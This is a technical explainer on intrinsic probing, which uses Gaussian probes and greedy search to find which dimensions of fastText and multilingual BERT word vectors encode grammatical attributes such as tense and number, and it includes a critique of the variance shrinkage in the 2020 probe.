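# Intrinsic probing by dimension selection: Gaussian and latent-variable probes of word representations

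## Word representations, grammatical attributes and the problem of choosing dimensions

Intrinsic probing is a method for finding where a language model's representation of a word encodes grammatical information. The model represents each word as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the method looks for the positions in that list that separate past-tense verbs from present-tense ones, or singular nouns from plural ones. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) introduced the term in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* to distinguish the method from older probing, which tested only whether the vector encodes the information at all.

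Choosing dimensions is difficult mostly because of the computation required. A vector has hundreds of dimensions, there are astronomically many ways to choose a few dozen of them, and the obvious procedure trains a new classifier for each choice. Two probes, one from 2020 and one from 2022, avoid this because each needs to be fitted only once. Their best-known result is that multilingual models tend to use the same dimensions for the same grammatical category in different languages.

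### Words as vectors

fastText, a word-vector library from Facebook's AI researchers, gives each word form one vector of 300 numbers, while multilingual BERT (m-BERT), a language model from Google, gives each occurrence of a word a vector of 768 numbers that depends on the sentence around it. The English verb "make" shows the difference. It is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make". fastText has one vector for both, so that vector can reflect at best how the form usually behaves. m-BERT produces two different vectors, and the difference between them may carry the number.

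fastText does have a direct route to grammar through spelling. Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, computed a word's vector by adding up vectors for the character sequences inside it, plus one for the whole word. The released vectors, according to fastText's *Word vectors for 157 languages*, use sequences of five characters. "Walked" and "talked" share the sequence "alked", and therefore share part of their vectors.

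m-BERT learned by filling in hidden words in text from the 104 languages with the largest Wikipedias, as Hugging Face's *BERT multilingual base model (cased)* records, with no human labels of any kind. Nobody told it what a tense is. It also splits rarer words into pieces, and studies that need one vector per word average the vectors of the pieces. XLM-R is a later multilingual model of the same general design, which *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) introduced. It covers 100 languages and beat m-BERT by up to 23% in accuracy on classification tasks in languages with little training text.

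Each position in a vector is a *dimension*. Many papers say "neuron" instead.

### Attributes, values and where the labels come from

A morphosyntactic attribute is a grammatical category that languages mark on words, such as tense, number, case or gender. Each attribute has a set of values, such as past and present for tense, or singular and plural for number. The English word "has" marks person (third), number (singular) and tense (present) at once.

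To look for an attribute in a vector, a researcher needs many words whose values for that attribute are already known. The probing studies get them from Universal Dependencies (UD), a collection of treebanks, which are texts with a grammatical label on every word. Version 2.1 of UD contained 102 treebanks in 60 languages. The studies convert UD's labels to the scheme used by UniMorph, a project that labels word forms outside any sentence, in inflection tables taken from Wiktionary. UniMorph's scheme is more systematic than UD's and has at least 212 values across 23 attributes.

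McCarthy, Silfverberg and colleagues (2018) wrote the conversion in *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology*. It starts from a list of 140 correspondences between single values, then applies corrections for each language. Some correspondences are trivial, but others involve more than one category. For example, UD marks the Spanish verb "mandaba" ("he commanded") as *imperfect* tense, following Spanish grammar books, while UniMorph marks it as past tense and imperfective aspect.

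The UD and UniMorph schemes match better in their definitions than in their data. *UniMorph 2.0* (2018) reports that about 68% of UD features have a direct UniMorph equivalent, enough to cover 97.04% of complete UD tags. When McCarthy and colleagues looked up converted labels in the UniMorph tables, they recovered 64.13% on average across languages, though gaps in the data on either side account for some of the shortfall. The annotations also contain mistakes. One treebank labels Spanish "vas" ("you go") as feminine plural, presumably because it ends like a feminine plural noun. "Refrescante" ("refreshing") has the same form for both genders in Spanish and Portuguese, but only the Portuguese annotators marked it as masculine.

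Errors like these probably matter little for a single language with thousands of examples, but they matter more in comparisons between languages, because two treebanks may use the same label for different things. The standard example is the dative, a name linguists use for cases in Russian, Korean and Turkish that differ in many ways.

### Probes, extrinsic and intrinsic

A probe is a classifier trained to predict an attribute's value from a representation, while the language model that produced the representation stays fixed. For English tense, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used 8,129 present-tense and 9,359 past-tense words for training, another 2,059 words for choosing dimensions, and 1,921 for the final test. If the probe predicts tense well on words it has not seen, the vectors contain information that correlates with tense.

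Extrinsic probing tests only whether a representation encodes an attribute. Intrinsic probing also identifies which dimensions the probe needs, and hence whether the information is *focal* (concentrated in a few dimensions) or *dispersed* (spread over many). In either case, it finds only correlation. A dimension may predict tense very well even if the language model never uses it to produce a tensed verb.

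Write $h \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for a word's vector, $D = \{1,\dots,d\}$ for the full set of dimensions, $C$ for some subset of them, and $h_C$ for the shorter vector that keeps only the dimensions in $C$. Let $v$ be the value of the attribute. The task that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues called dimension selection is

$$C^\star = \underset{C \subseteq D,\ |C| \le k}{\operatorname{argmax}} \ \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta_C}\!\left(v^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\right)$$

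The goal is to find the set of at most $k$ dimensions whose probe gives the highest total log-probability to the correct values of $N$ held-out words. The words must be held out because a flexible probe can always fit its training words better when it gets more dimensions, useful or not. The main difficulty is that an ordinary classifier needs its own parameters $\theta_C$ for each set $C$, so scoring a new set means training a new probe.

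### Why exhaustive search fails

m-BERT has 294,528 pairs of dimensions, which a patient person with fast probes could work through. It has roughly $10^{79}$ sets of 50.

Choosing the best subset of dimensions is NP-hard in general, which means that a fast method guaranteed to work on every input would also yield fast methods for many famous problems that have no known ones. The large number of possible subsets doesn't prove this by itself, since many problems with huge search spaces can be solved quickly. For the NP-hardness claim, the 2020 paper cites *Computing optimal subsets* (Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, 2007), which studies how to pick a preferred set of items in decision support, a different setting from word vectors.

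A more closely related problem comes from linear regression, where the task is to approximate a target column of numbers by a weighted sum of only $k$ columns from a table. Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014), in *Variable Selection is Hard*, credit Natarajan with a proof that this is hard. The proof starts from an NP-hard covering puzzle: given $3k$ items and a list of sets with three items each, decide whether $k$ of the sets can cover every item. Each set becomes a column with a 1 in the rows of its three items and 0 elsewhere, and the target is a column of 1s. If a cover exists, its $k$ sets cannot overlap, so their columns add up to the target exactly. If none exists, any $k$ columns leave some row at 0 where the target has a 1, so no weights can reproduce the target. A quick way of finding the best $k$ columns would therefore quickly solve the puzzle.

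Foster and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that the problem stays intractable even if an algorithm may both use considerably more than $k$ columns and miss the target by a margin. *Relax-and-Sparsify Approximation Algorithms for Sparse Ridge Regression* (2026) proved that a regularised version is hard even when the table has rank 2, by a reduction from the problem of picking exactly $k$ whole numbers that add up to a given total.

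These results concern regression on worst-case data. Real word vectors may well be easier, but nobody has identified a structure in them that would let a general-purpose probe avoid trying every subset of dimensions, so in practice everyone approximates.

### Why greedy search is still too slow

The natural approximation is greedy selection, which scores each dimension alone and keeps the best, then tries every remaining dimension alongside it and keeps the best pair, and continues this way until it has selected $k$ dimensions.

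Greedy selection can miss good sets of dimensions. Suppose a verb is past exactly when two dimensions have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. Neither dimension alone then helps predict whether the verb is past, so a greedy search gains nothing by adding either one first, even though the two together determine the answer. Foster and colleagues note that in linear regression the same stepwise procedure is guaranteed to perform well when the columns are far from redundant, but can do badly otherwise. There is no comparable guarantee for probes. Most people would still accept these risks if greedy selection took little computation.

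It isn't cheap. The first round over m-BERT's 768 dimensions trains 768 probes, the second 767, and the fiftieth 719:

$$768 + 767 + \dots + 719 = 37{,}175$$

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues gave the rougher figure of 38,400 probes (768 × 50). Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, gave 37,893, which counts a 51st round. Both figures are for a single attribute in a single language. The 2022 study covered 29 language-attribute pairs, which would have required training more than a million probes. For English number on one consumer graphics card, Stańczak and colleagues reported that retraining for each set took multiple hours, while probes that don't need retraining took minutes or even seconds. They ran the retrained version on only six attributes, for comparison.

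Greedy selection needs a *decomposable* probe, which a researcher can fit once on all dimensions and then use to derive a probe for any subset with almost no further computation. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues knew of no such probe in the literature and built their own from Gaussian distributions.

### Ranking dimensions by weight

An earlier method takes less computation because it doesn't search over sets of dimensions. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018; published at AAAI 2019), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues trained one linear classifier on the whole vector and used its weights to judge the importance of each dimension.

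The classifier is a logistic regression. It gives each value $v$ a weight vector $\theta_v$, scores the value by $\theta_v \cdot h$, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training minimises

$$-\sum_n \log p_\theta\!\left(v^{(n)} \mid h^{(n)}\right) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The two added terms penalize large weights and are together known as the elastic net. The $\lambda_1$ term pushes many weights to zero, and the $\lambda_2$ term spreads weight across correlated dimensions. After training, Dalvi and colleagues sorted the dimensions for each value by absolute weight. To get one list for the whole attribute, they took the top dimensions that make up a small percentage of each value's total weight and pooled them. They then raised the percentage slightly and added any new dimensions.

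They tested the lists on translation models and language models built from LSTMs, recurrent networks that predate BERT's design. On English parts of speech, with vectors from a translation model, the full classifier was 93.5% accurate. Zeroing all but the top tenth of the dimensions reduced its accuracy to 69.8%, and keeping only the bottom tenth reduced it to 15.8%. So the order reflects which dimensions that classifier relies on.

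The results looked different when Dalvi and colleagues trained new classifiers on only some of the dimensions. A classifier trained on the top tenth reached 89.1%, and one trained on the bottom tenth reached 80.6%. They inferred that the information is spread through the network, with more of it near the top of the list. That seems right, but the result also means that a dimension can rank very low and still belong to a group that performs nearly as well, because the ranking comes from one classifier's weights and other classifiers can solve the task with different dimensions.

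Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that ranking dimensions by their classifier weights would be fragile, because the weights depend on the correlation between dimensions, their variance and the penalties. They did not test this with a direct comparison, but a small example shows how it could happen. If two dimensions are exact copies of each other, the classifier's predictions depend only on the sum of their two weights, and the data don't determine how to divide that sum. The $\lambda_1$ penalty is the same for a weight of 1 on one copy as for a weight of 0.5 on each. The $\lambda_2$ penalty is smaller for the even split, since $0.5^2 + 0.5^2$ is less than $1^2$. With the even split, both copies rank below a third dimension with a weight of 0.6, even if either copy alone would predict the attribute better than that dimension does.

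Correlation can also give a useless dimension a high rank. If one dimension is tense plus noise, and another is only the same noise, the best classifier subtracts the second from the first. The second then gets a large weight, even though it contains no information about tense on its own. Scale can also distort the ranking, because a dimension whose values are a hundred times smaller needs a weight a hundred times larger to have the same effect.

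Dalvi and colleagues say that regularisation directly controls the final ranking of dimensions. In their grid of settings for English parts of speech, accuracy stayed between 93.4% and 94.0% whenever both regularisation penalties were at $10^{-5}$ or below, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one of these settings, or the ranking it produces, over another. Stańczak and colleagues later found that the probe is not very sensitive to these settings unless they are extreme. This suggests that the probe's predictive performance is stable, but it does not show whether the order of the dimensions is equally stable.

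The alternative is to judge a set of dimensions by how well a probe performs with it, which again requires the formula and its log-likelihood.

### From log-likelihood to information

The log-likelihood in the selection formula is closely related to mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $V$ be the value of the attribute for a random word and $H_C$ the chosen part of its vector. Then

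$$\mathrm{MI}(V; H_C) = \mathrm{H}(V) - \mathrm{H}(V \mid H_C)$$

Here $\mathrm{H}(V) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$ is the entropy of the attribute, its uncertainty in bits before the vector is seen. An attribute with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. The second term is the uncertainty that remains after the vector is seen. It is hard to compute because it depends on the true probabilities $p(v \mid h_C)$, which are unknown.

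A probe supplies approximate probabilities $q(v \mid h_C)$. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, spell out what happens when these stand in for the true ones. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{H}(V \mid H_C) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(v \mid h_C)\big] = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(v \mid h_C)\big]}_{\text{cross-entropy } \mathrm{H}_q} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(v \mid h_C)}{q(v \mid h_C)}\right]}_{\text{average KL divergence}}$$

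The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, and

$$\mathrm{MI}(V; H_C) \ \ge\ \mathrm{H}(V) - \mathrm{H}_q, \qquad \mathrm{H}_q \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 q\!\left(v^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\right)$$

The estimate on the right is the average negative log-likelihood on held-out words. For fixed words and a fixed attribute, then, choosing the set with the best held-out log-likelihood is the same as choosing the set with the highest estimated information. Dividing by the entropy gives normalised mutual information,

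$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{\mathrm{H}(V) - \mathrm{H}_q}{\mathrm{H}(V)}$$

the estimated share of the attribute's uncertainty that the dimensions remove. It makes a two-way contrast like English number comparable with a case system of ten values.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to estimate information should use the best probe available, because a better probe gives a tighter bound. This went against common advice at the time. Many researchers preferred simple probes, for fear that a powerful one would learn the task by itself and reveal little about the representation. In intrinsic probing, the gap between the bound and the true value can also differ from one set of dimensions to the next, so the set with the highest score may just be the set that suits the probe.

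Two different sentences will almost never produce the same vector, so in principle a vector contains all the information in its sentence, and there is little point in asking how much grammatical information it holds in total. The same reasoning seems to apply to a single dimension, if it could be read with unlimited precision. An NMI figure therefore makes more sense as a measure of how much one kind of probe, with limited training data, can extract from the dimensions.

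### Confidence counts, and accuracy ignores it

Accuracy, the usual score for a classifier, depends only on which value gets the highest probability. NMI also depends on how high that probability is. For example, a probe for an attribute with two equally likely values might be right on 9 words in 10 and always give the same probability, its confidence, to the value it picks. Its log loss is then $-\log_2(\text{confidence})$ bits for each word it gets right and $-\log_2(1 - \text{confidence})$ bits for each word it gets wrong.

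| Confidence | Accuracy | Bits per correct word | Bits per wrong word | Average bits | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.152 | 3.32 | 0.469 | 0.53 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.998 | 0.00 |
| 0.9999 | 90% | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 1.329 | −0.33 |

A probe that labels nine words in ten correctly gets its best score when its confidence is 0.9, matching its accuracy. At 0.999, the penalty for the wrong words is so large that the probe does no better than assigning 50–50 to every word regardless of its vector. At 0.9999, it does worse. True mutual information is never negative, so a negative NMI estimate means only that the probe's probabilities are bad, and the dimensions could still be excellent.

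Accuracy can also be misleading when one value is much more common than the others. In Latin, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy across attributes, but always guessing the most common value also gives 65%. The probe's NMI-based score for Latin was roughly zero.

The penalty for overconfidence also affects the estimate as a set grows. An extra dimension can never reduce the true information in the set, because one could always ignore it, but a fitted probe does not necessarily do so. If the new dimension violates the probe's assumptions, the probabilities can become more extreme and less accurate, and the estimated NMI can fall with every dimension added.

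## The Gaussian probe of 2020 and how one fit scores any subset

Most probes compute a probability for each value directly from a word's vector. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues instead modeled how the vectors for each value are distributed. For tense, their probe fits one distribution to the vectors of past-tense words and another to those of present-tense words, then labels a new word according to which distribution more plausibly produced its vector. Each distribution is a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. They chose it mainly because fitting a Gaussian over 768 dimensions also gives a Gaussian over every subset of those dimensions.

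### The model

The probe starts with $p(v)$, the probability of each value before anyone looks at the vector. For English tense, the training words give about 0.46 for present and 0.54 for past. Then, for each value $v$, the probe has a Gaussian over vectors:

$$p(h \mid v) = \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|2\pi\Sigma_v|}} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (h-\mu_v)^\top \Sigma_v^{-1} (h-\mu_v)\right)$$

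The mean $\mu_v$ is the average vector of words with that value. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$ has the variance of each dimension on its diagonal, and its other entries measure how pairs of dimensions vary together. The density is highest at the mean and falls with distance from it, more slowly in directions where the words are widely spread.

Bayes' rule turns these into a probe:

$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})}$$

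The sum in the denominator is short, because even the attribute with the most values in UniMorph, case, has only 32.

Statisticians call this classifier quadratic discriminant analysis. For two values $a$ and $b$, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} - \tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_a|}{|\Sigma_b|} - \tfrac12 (h-\mu_a)^\top\Sigma_a^{-1}(h-\mu_a) + \tfrac12 (h-\mu_b)^\top\Sigma_b^{-1}(h-\mu_b)$$

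If both values have the same covariance, the squared terms in $h$ cancel and the boundary between the values is flat, as it is for a linear classifier. Otherwise the boundary can curve, and in two dimensions it can be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola.

The Gaussian probe can outperform logistic regression even on a single dimension. Suppose two equally common values both average 0 on a dimension, but one has variance 1 and the other variance 9. The Gaussian probe assigns a word to the value with variance 9 whenever the dimension is above 1.57 or below −1.57, and is right 74% of the time. Logistic regression on the same dimension learns a weight of zero, so it is right only 50% of the time.

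Torroba Hennigen and colleagues defended the Gaussian as a good default, arguing that it makes the fewest further assumptions of any distribution with a given mean and covariance. That is a reason to choose it when nothing else is known, but not evidence that word vectors are Gaussian. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the vectors probably aren't, and the paper lists this among its limitations.

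### Reading off the probe for a subset

Suppose an analyst wants a probe that uses only dimensions 17 and 402. With a Gaussian, this takes no new training. The analyst keeps entries 17 and 402 of each mean, keeps the four entries of each covariance matrix where rows 17 and 402 meet columns 17 and 402, and throws the rest away. In general,

$$p(h_C \mid v) = \mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C},\ \Sigma_{v,CC})$$

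where $\mu_{v,C}$ is the part of the mean that belongs to the set $C$ and $\Sigma_{v,CC}$ is the matching block of the covariance matrix. Bayes' rule then gives $p(v \mid h_C)$, with the same $p(v)$ as before.

This is exact because any group of coordinates from a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, and a mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian completely. The mean of dimension 17 and its covariance with dimension 402 don't depend on which other dimensions are included, so integrating out the other 766 leaves both unchanged.

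A logistic regression has no such shortcut, because its weight for one dimension depends on which other dimensions it was trained with. The Gaussian probe has similar weights in its inverse covariance $\Sigma_v^{-1}$, and they can't be reused for a subset either, because a block of the inverse generally differs from the inverse of the corresponding block of $\Sigma_v$. The probe avoids this problem by storing $\Sigma_v$, so one can select the block first and then invert it.

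### The prior and the posterior

Computing each mean and covariance directly from the training words fails on the full vector whenever a value has fewer words than the vector has dimensions. The Irish training set, for instance, has 177 plural words. In a space of 768 dimensions, 177 points vary along at most 176 independent directions. Their covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, and the density can't be computed because its formula uses that inverse.

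Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dealt with this by adding a prior, a distribution over the means and covariances that seem plausible before the data come in. They used the Gaussian-inverse-Wishart prior:

$$\Sigma_v \sim \mathrm{IW}(\Lambda_0, \nu_0), \qquad \mu_v \mid \Sigma_v \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_0, \tfrac{1}{k_0}\Sigma_v\right)$$

The inverse-Wishart (IW) is a standard distribution over covariance matrices. $\Lambda_0$ sets its scale, and a larger $\nu_0$ concentrates it. $\mu_0$ is the prior guess for the mean, and this guess has the same weight as $k_0$ observed words.

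This prior is convenient because the posterior, the updated distribution after seeing the data, has the same form. Let $N$ be the number of training words with value $v$, $\bar h$ their average vector, and $S = \sum_i (h^{(i)}-\bar h)(h^{(i)}-\bar h)^\top$ their total scatter around it. The updates are

$$k_n = k_0 + N, \qquad \nu_n = \nu_0 + N, \qquad \mu_n = \frac{k_0\mu_0 + N\bar h}{k_n}$$

$$\Lambda_n = \Lambda_0 + S + \frac{N k_0}{N + k_0}(\bar h - \mu_0)(\bar h - \mu_0)^\top$$

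Fitting the Gaussian probe takes one pass over the data to compute the sums that give its means and covariances, whereas training a neural probe takes many rounds of gradient descent.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues took their settings from earlier statistical work. They set $\mu_0$ to the empirical mean and $k_0$ to 0.01, so the prior guess for the mean counts as a hundredth of a word and has almost no effect. They set $\Lambda_0$ to the empirical covariance with every off-diagonal entry replaced by zero, and $\nu_0$ to $d + 2$, where $d$ is the length of the vector. This choice of $\nu_0$ makes the prior's average covariance equal to $\Lambda_0$, so under the prior, dimensions are expected to be uncorrelated and to have roughly the variances seen in the data. Adding $\Lambda_0$ to the scatter makes the matrix invertible for any number of words above one. A single word has no variance,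 so the prior would fail there, but they dropped any value with fewer than 100 word types in any part of the data.

The greedy search scores sets of up to 50 dimensions. In sets that small, the covariance for a value with more than 100 words would normally be invertible without any prior. The prior also does little to correct noisy correlations. It adds one word's worth of variance to the diagonal, which multiplies each correlation by about $N/(N+1)$, a reduction of less than 1% even for the Irish plurals. So the prior's main effect in these sets comes from how the probe turns the posterior into a single estimate.

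### The mode and its divisor

A fully Bayesian probe would average its predictions over every mean and covariance in the posterior, weighted by how plausible each one is. The 2020 probe is Bayesian in a more limited sense. It takes only the posterior's mode, the single most probable mean and covariance, and treats them as if they were known for certain:

$$\mu_v^\star = \mu_n, \qquad \Sigma_v^\star = \frac{\Lambda_n}{\nu_n + d + 2}$$

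Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found this sufficient for their purposes and left a fully Bayesian version to future work.

The choice also shrinks the fitted variances, which the paper doesn't discuss. Since $\nu_n = N + d + 2$, the covariance estimate divides the scatter by $N + 2d + 4$, while an ordinary sample covariance divides it by about $N$. With m-BERT's 768 dimensions, the divisor is $N + 1{,}540$. For a value with 1,000 training words, the fitted variances are therefore $1{,}001/2{,}540$, or about 0.39, times the variances in the data. Adding 1,539 imaginary words to the sample, all exactly at the average, would have the same effect.

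The table applies the formula to some of the study's own word counts.

| Value | Training words | Fitted variance / sample variance, m-BERT | Same, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish plural | 177 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Irish singular | 1,181 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| English present | 8,129 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| English past | 9,359 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The shrinkage comes from using this particular mode. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, gives formulas for two other summaries of the same posterior. With the 2020 settings, the mean covariance has a divisor of $N + 1$, and the mode computed over inverse covariances has a divisor of $N + 2$. Either would have left the variances almost unchanged. The mode depends on whether the distribution is expressed over covariances or their inverses, and in 768 dimensions the difference is large.

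Selecting a subset doesn't remove the problem, because the division happens before the selection. Fitting the same model to a single dimension from scratch would mean dividing by $N + 6$, whereas the variance read off the full m-BERT probe for that dimension has already been divided by $N + 1{,}540$.

NeuroX, an open-source toolkit for studying units in language models, includes a version of the probe that follows the formula. It is adapted from the code for *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* by Antverg and Belinkov (2021). The code sets $\nu_0$ to $d + 2$, fits the full vector, divides by $\nu_n + d + 2$, and only then selects dimensions. This is a reimplementation, so it shows how other researchers read the 2020 paper, and the code behind that paper's results could differ.

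### How much overconfidence this causes

When the two values have the same number of words and the same covariance, shrinking that covariance to 0.39 of its size multiplies the probe's log-odds by 2.54. For example, if singular words average −1 on a dimension and plural words average +1, both with variance 1, a word at +1 should get a probability of 0.88 for plural, but the shrunken probe gives it 0.994.

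The boundary between the values stays at 0, so accuracy stays at 84.1%, but the NMI estimate falls. The correct probabilities give an NMI of 0.49. With 1,000 words per value, the fastText version of the formula would give 0.44 for the same dimension, and the m-BERT version would give 0.28. NMI comparisons between the two models therefore favor fastText simply because its vectors have fewer dimensions. This bias is small for English tense but could be large for attributes with little data.

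The problem is worse for weak dimensions. If the class averages are −0.3 and +0.3, the dimension alone predicts the value with 61.8% accuracy and has a true NMI of about 0.06, but the shrunken m-BERT probe would estimate −0.04. A dimension with no information gets 0, so a search guided by log-likelihood would rank it above the informative one.

The shrinkage can also change the labels when one value is rarer than the other. In the Irish data, the plural Gaussian is shrunk far more than the singular one, so a plural word at a normal distance from the plural average looks like an extreme outlier for a plural. The resulting penalty on plural words grows with each added dimension. Suppose both values are truly Gaussian with the same covariance, and far enough apart in some set of 50 m-BERT dimensions for an ideal classifier to reach 99% accuracy. With this formula, the probe would still label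 almost every plural word as singular.

Stańczak and colleagues later found that the Gaussian probe's information estimates fall as dimensions are added, and attributed this to non-Gaussian dimensions. That is probably part of the cause, but the divisor would produce the same kind of decline on perfectly Gaussian data whenever the values have unequal counts.

Full Bayesian averaging would avoid the shrinkage. As Murphy shows, averaging over this posterior replaces each Gaussian with a Student t-distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but gives more probability to distant points. The distribution for any subset of dimensions can still be found by selecting entries, and with the 2020 settings the full distribution's covariance is nearly that of the sample. Minka's *Inferring a Gaussian distribution* (1998) reported a simulated classification experiment in which full averaging did better than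 maximum-likelihood and unbiased estimates, although the comparison didn't include the mode. Multiplying each fitted covariance by $(N + 2d + 4)/N$ would also correct the shrinkage, with less computation.

### Greedy selection worked by hand

Having a probe for every subset makes greedy selection practical. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fitted the probe on the training words and scored candidate sets by log-likelihood on the validation words. They selected 50 dimensions, continuing even when the best available addition lowered the score. An informative dimension can still contain a few outliers that the probe misclassifies with high confidence, and stopping early would have excluded such dimensions.

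An example with three dimensions shows which dimensions the search selects. It assumes that singular and plural are equally common, that every dimension has variance 1 within each value, and that both values have the same covariance. It leaves out the shrinkage.

| Dimension | Singular average | Plural average | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 | −0.9 | +0.9 | 81.6% |

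Within each value, the correlation is 0.8 between dimensions 1 and 2, 0.95 between dimensions 1 and 3, and 0.76 between dimensions 2 and 3.

Write $m$ for the plural averages of the dimensions in a set and $\Sigma$ for their covariance. The best possible accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{m^\top \Sigma^{-1} m}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For Gaussian values like these, ordering sets by accuracy is the same as ordering them by expected log-likelihood, so accuracy can stand in for the score.

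In the first round, dimension 1 wins with $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$.

In the second round, the search tries each remaining dimension alongside it. For a dimension $j$ with correlation $r$ to dimension 1, the quantity under the square root becomes

$$m_1^2 + \frac{(m_j - r\,m_1)^2}{1 - r^2}$$

The added term compares the plural average of dimension $j$ with the average predicted from dimension 1 alone. For dimension 3, the prediction is 0.95 and the actual average is 0.9. The gap of 0.05 adds only 0.026, raising accuracy to $\Phi(1.013) = 84.4\%$, because dimension 3, though a good predictor on its own, repeats information already in dimension 1.

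For dimension 2, the prediction is 0.8 and the actual average is 0. That gap adds 1.78, and accuracy jumps to $\Phi(1.667) = 95.2\%$.

Dimension 2 helps because it measures noise that also affects dimension 1 and is unrelated to number. When dimension 2 is high, dimension 1 tends to be too high. Subtracting 0.8 times dimension 2 from dimension 1 leaves the class averages at −1 and +1 but reduces the variance from 1 to 0.36. The standard deviation falls to 0.6, so each average is now 1.67 standard deviations from the boundary.

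Greedy selection therefore takes dimension 1, then 2, then 3, and the accuracy with all three is 95.3%. Ranking the dimensions by each one's individual accuracy would have put 1 and 3 first, and that pair gets 84.4%. The remaining pair, 2 and 3, gets 91.7%, so greedy selection found the best pair here.

Dimension 2 comes second in the order and raises the probe's accuracy once dimension 1 is in the set, but it has no information about number by itself. An analyst therefore can't tell from the order which dimensions encode number. Weight-based ranking had the same problem with such dimensions, and selecting by performance doesn't remove it. To learn what a selected dimension does on its own, the analyst also has to look at its class averages.

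The search also doesn't always find the best set. In the earlier example, a verb is past tense exactly when two dimensions have the same sign. The Gaussian probe can represent this with a positive correlation between the dimensions for past tense and a negative one for present, but neither dimension improves the score on its own, so the greedy search has no basis for picking either one first. Antverg and Belinkov point out that an informative dimension may also never be selected if its values are far from Gaussian, because the probe models it badly and the score barely improves.

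### What scoring a subset costs

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues describe getting a subset's probe from the full one as a constant-time step. That is fair for the parameters, since a program only copies entries out of an array, but scoring the subset still takes matrix algebra. For $k$ dimensions, a program has to factorise a $k \times k$ matrix for each value, which takes time that grows with $k^3$. It then has to compute the distance of every held-out word from every class average, which takes time that grows with $k^2$ per word.

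Scoring the words takes most of the time. For English tense, scoring the 2,059 words used for selection with one set of 50 dimensions takes about 10 million multiplications, while factorising the set's two matrices takes fewer than 100,000. The fiftieth round has 719 such sets. All 50 rounds take roughly 130 billion multiplications, which a graphics card can do in seconds if the program uses it efficiently.

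Ranking all 768 dimensions this way takes about 900 times as much arithmetic as ranking the first 50. NeuroX builds a new Gaussian for every candidate set, and users are advised to request fewer than 400 dimensions. A more efficient program could reuse work between rounds, because the log-density of an enlarged set is the log-density of the old set plus that of the new dimension given the old ones.

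NeuroX also departs from the 2020 procedure by choosing dimensions based on their score on the training words. This affects results because the search has no protection against dimensions that fit those words by chance.

For each value, a Gaussian over $d$ dimensions has $d$ averages and $d(d+1)/2$ distinct covariance entries. That makes 296,064 parameters per value for m-BERT and 45,450 for fastText, while a linear classifier on m-BERT would have 769. Storing the Gaussian's parameters takes little memory, but estimating them takes a lot of data. The 177 m-BERT vectors for Irish plurals contain only about 136,000 numbers, fewer than half the number of parameters to be estimated from them.

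The whole study, covering 36 languages and both kinds of vector, took 2 days and 19 hours on a rented machine with one Tesla K80, a graphics card that was already several years old in 2020.

### What the fitted distributions show

A linear classifier has one weight per dimension and value. The Gaussian probe estimates the average and spread of each dimension within each value, plus the correlations between dimensions. These statistics describe the words themselves, so an analyst can use them to answer some questions that can't be answered from the weights.

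In the worked example, a linear classifier trained on dimensions 1 and 2 would compute the log-odds of plural as $5.56\,h_1 - 4.44\,h_2$. The fitted Gaussians show that dimension 2 averages 0 for both singular and plural and is correlated with dimension 1, so it serves as a measure of noise. The weights alone would suggest that dimension 2 indicates singular and is nearly as important as dimension 1. The Gaussians also show why the weights cannot be reused for a smaller set of dimensions. Without dimension 2, the right weight for dimension 1 is 2, so just deleting the second term and keeping the weight of 5.56 would leave a far too confident classifier.

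The Gaussians can also distinguish two values that have the same average but different spreads, like the pair with variances 1 and 9, where a logistic regression would assign a weight of zero. Because the probe has a density for each value, an analyst can look for words that fit none of them. A linear classifier doesn't allow this check, and often labels such words with high confidence because they lie far from the boundary.

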